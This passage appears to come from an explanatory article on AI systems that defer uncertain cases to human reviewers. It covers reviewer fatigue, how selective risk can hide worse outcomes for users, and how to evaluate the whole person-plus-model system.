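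The payoff rule can include reviewer fatigue. Suppose one more deferred case lowers the reviewer's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on each of 60 later cases. That adds 0.06 expected errors, so the threshold for answering falls by 0.06, whatever the value of L. For the skilled pharmacist at L = 9, the threshold would drop from 0.96 to 0.90.

So far the evidence that systems can adapt to tiring reviewers comes mostly from simulations. Mou and colleagues also replayed real answers from three image labelers, chosen because their accuracy had declined. Allowing for the decline raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from zero. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests the case where reviewers are sometimes unavailable.

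### Measuring the whole system

Selective risk leaves out what happens after a handover, so it can improve while users get worse answers. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions, gets 5% of those wrong and defers the rest to an overloaded reviewer. The reviewer gets 40% of the deferred questions wrong, whereas the model would have got 20% of them wrong. Deferring lowers the model's selective risk from 9.5% to 5%, but raises the share of all users who receive a wrong answer from 9.5% to 15.5%.

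An evaluation should therefore follow every question to its final answer, whoever gives it, and compare the result with the person working alone and with the model answering everything. Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of the first comparison. Weighting the results by the number of reliable and unreliable predictions gives these totals:

| Correct decisions, all conditions | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
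|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Treatment | 73% | 75% | 77% |

By this measure, withholding was the best arrangement because the reliable predictions helped clinicians on the other conditions. A real system would gain less, since it would have to identify the unreliable predictions itself. The totals also don't show the extra missed treatments, so the evaluator needs to report errors on deferred cases separately and distinguish omissions from false alarms. The evaluator should compare these results with how similar reviewers do on the same cases without AI, in random order. Adding a group that isn't told when the system withholds a prediction would show whether the deferral message itself does harm.

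The evaluator should also record how many cases each reviewer receives per shift, how long users wait and how accuracy changes as the queue grows. A pilot with ten deferrals a day is weak evidence of how a service will perform when it sends the same pharmacist two hundred. If the model only advises users to ask someone else, the evaluator has to find out whether they reached anyone. The results should also include the users who reached no one and what happened to them while they waited.
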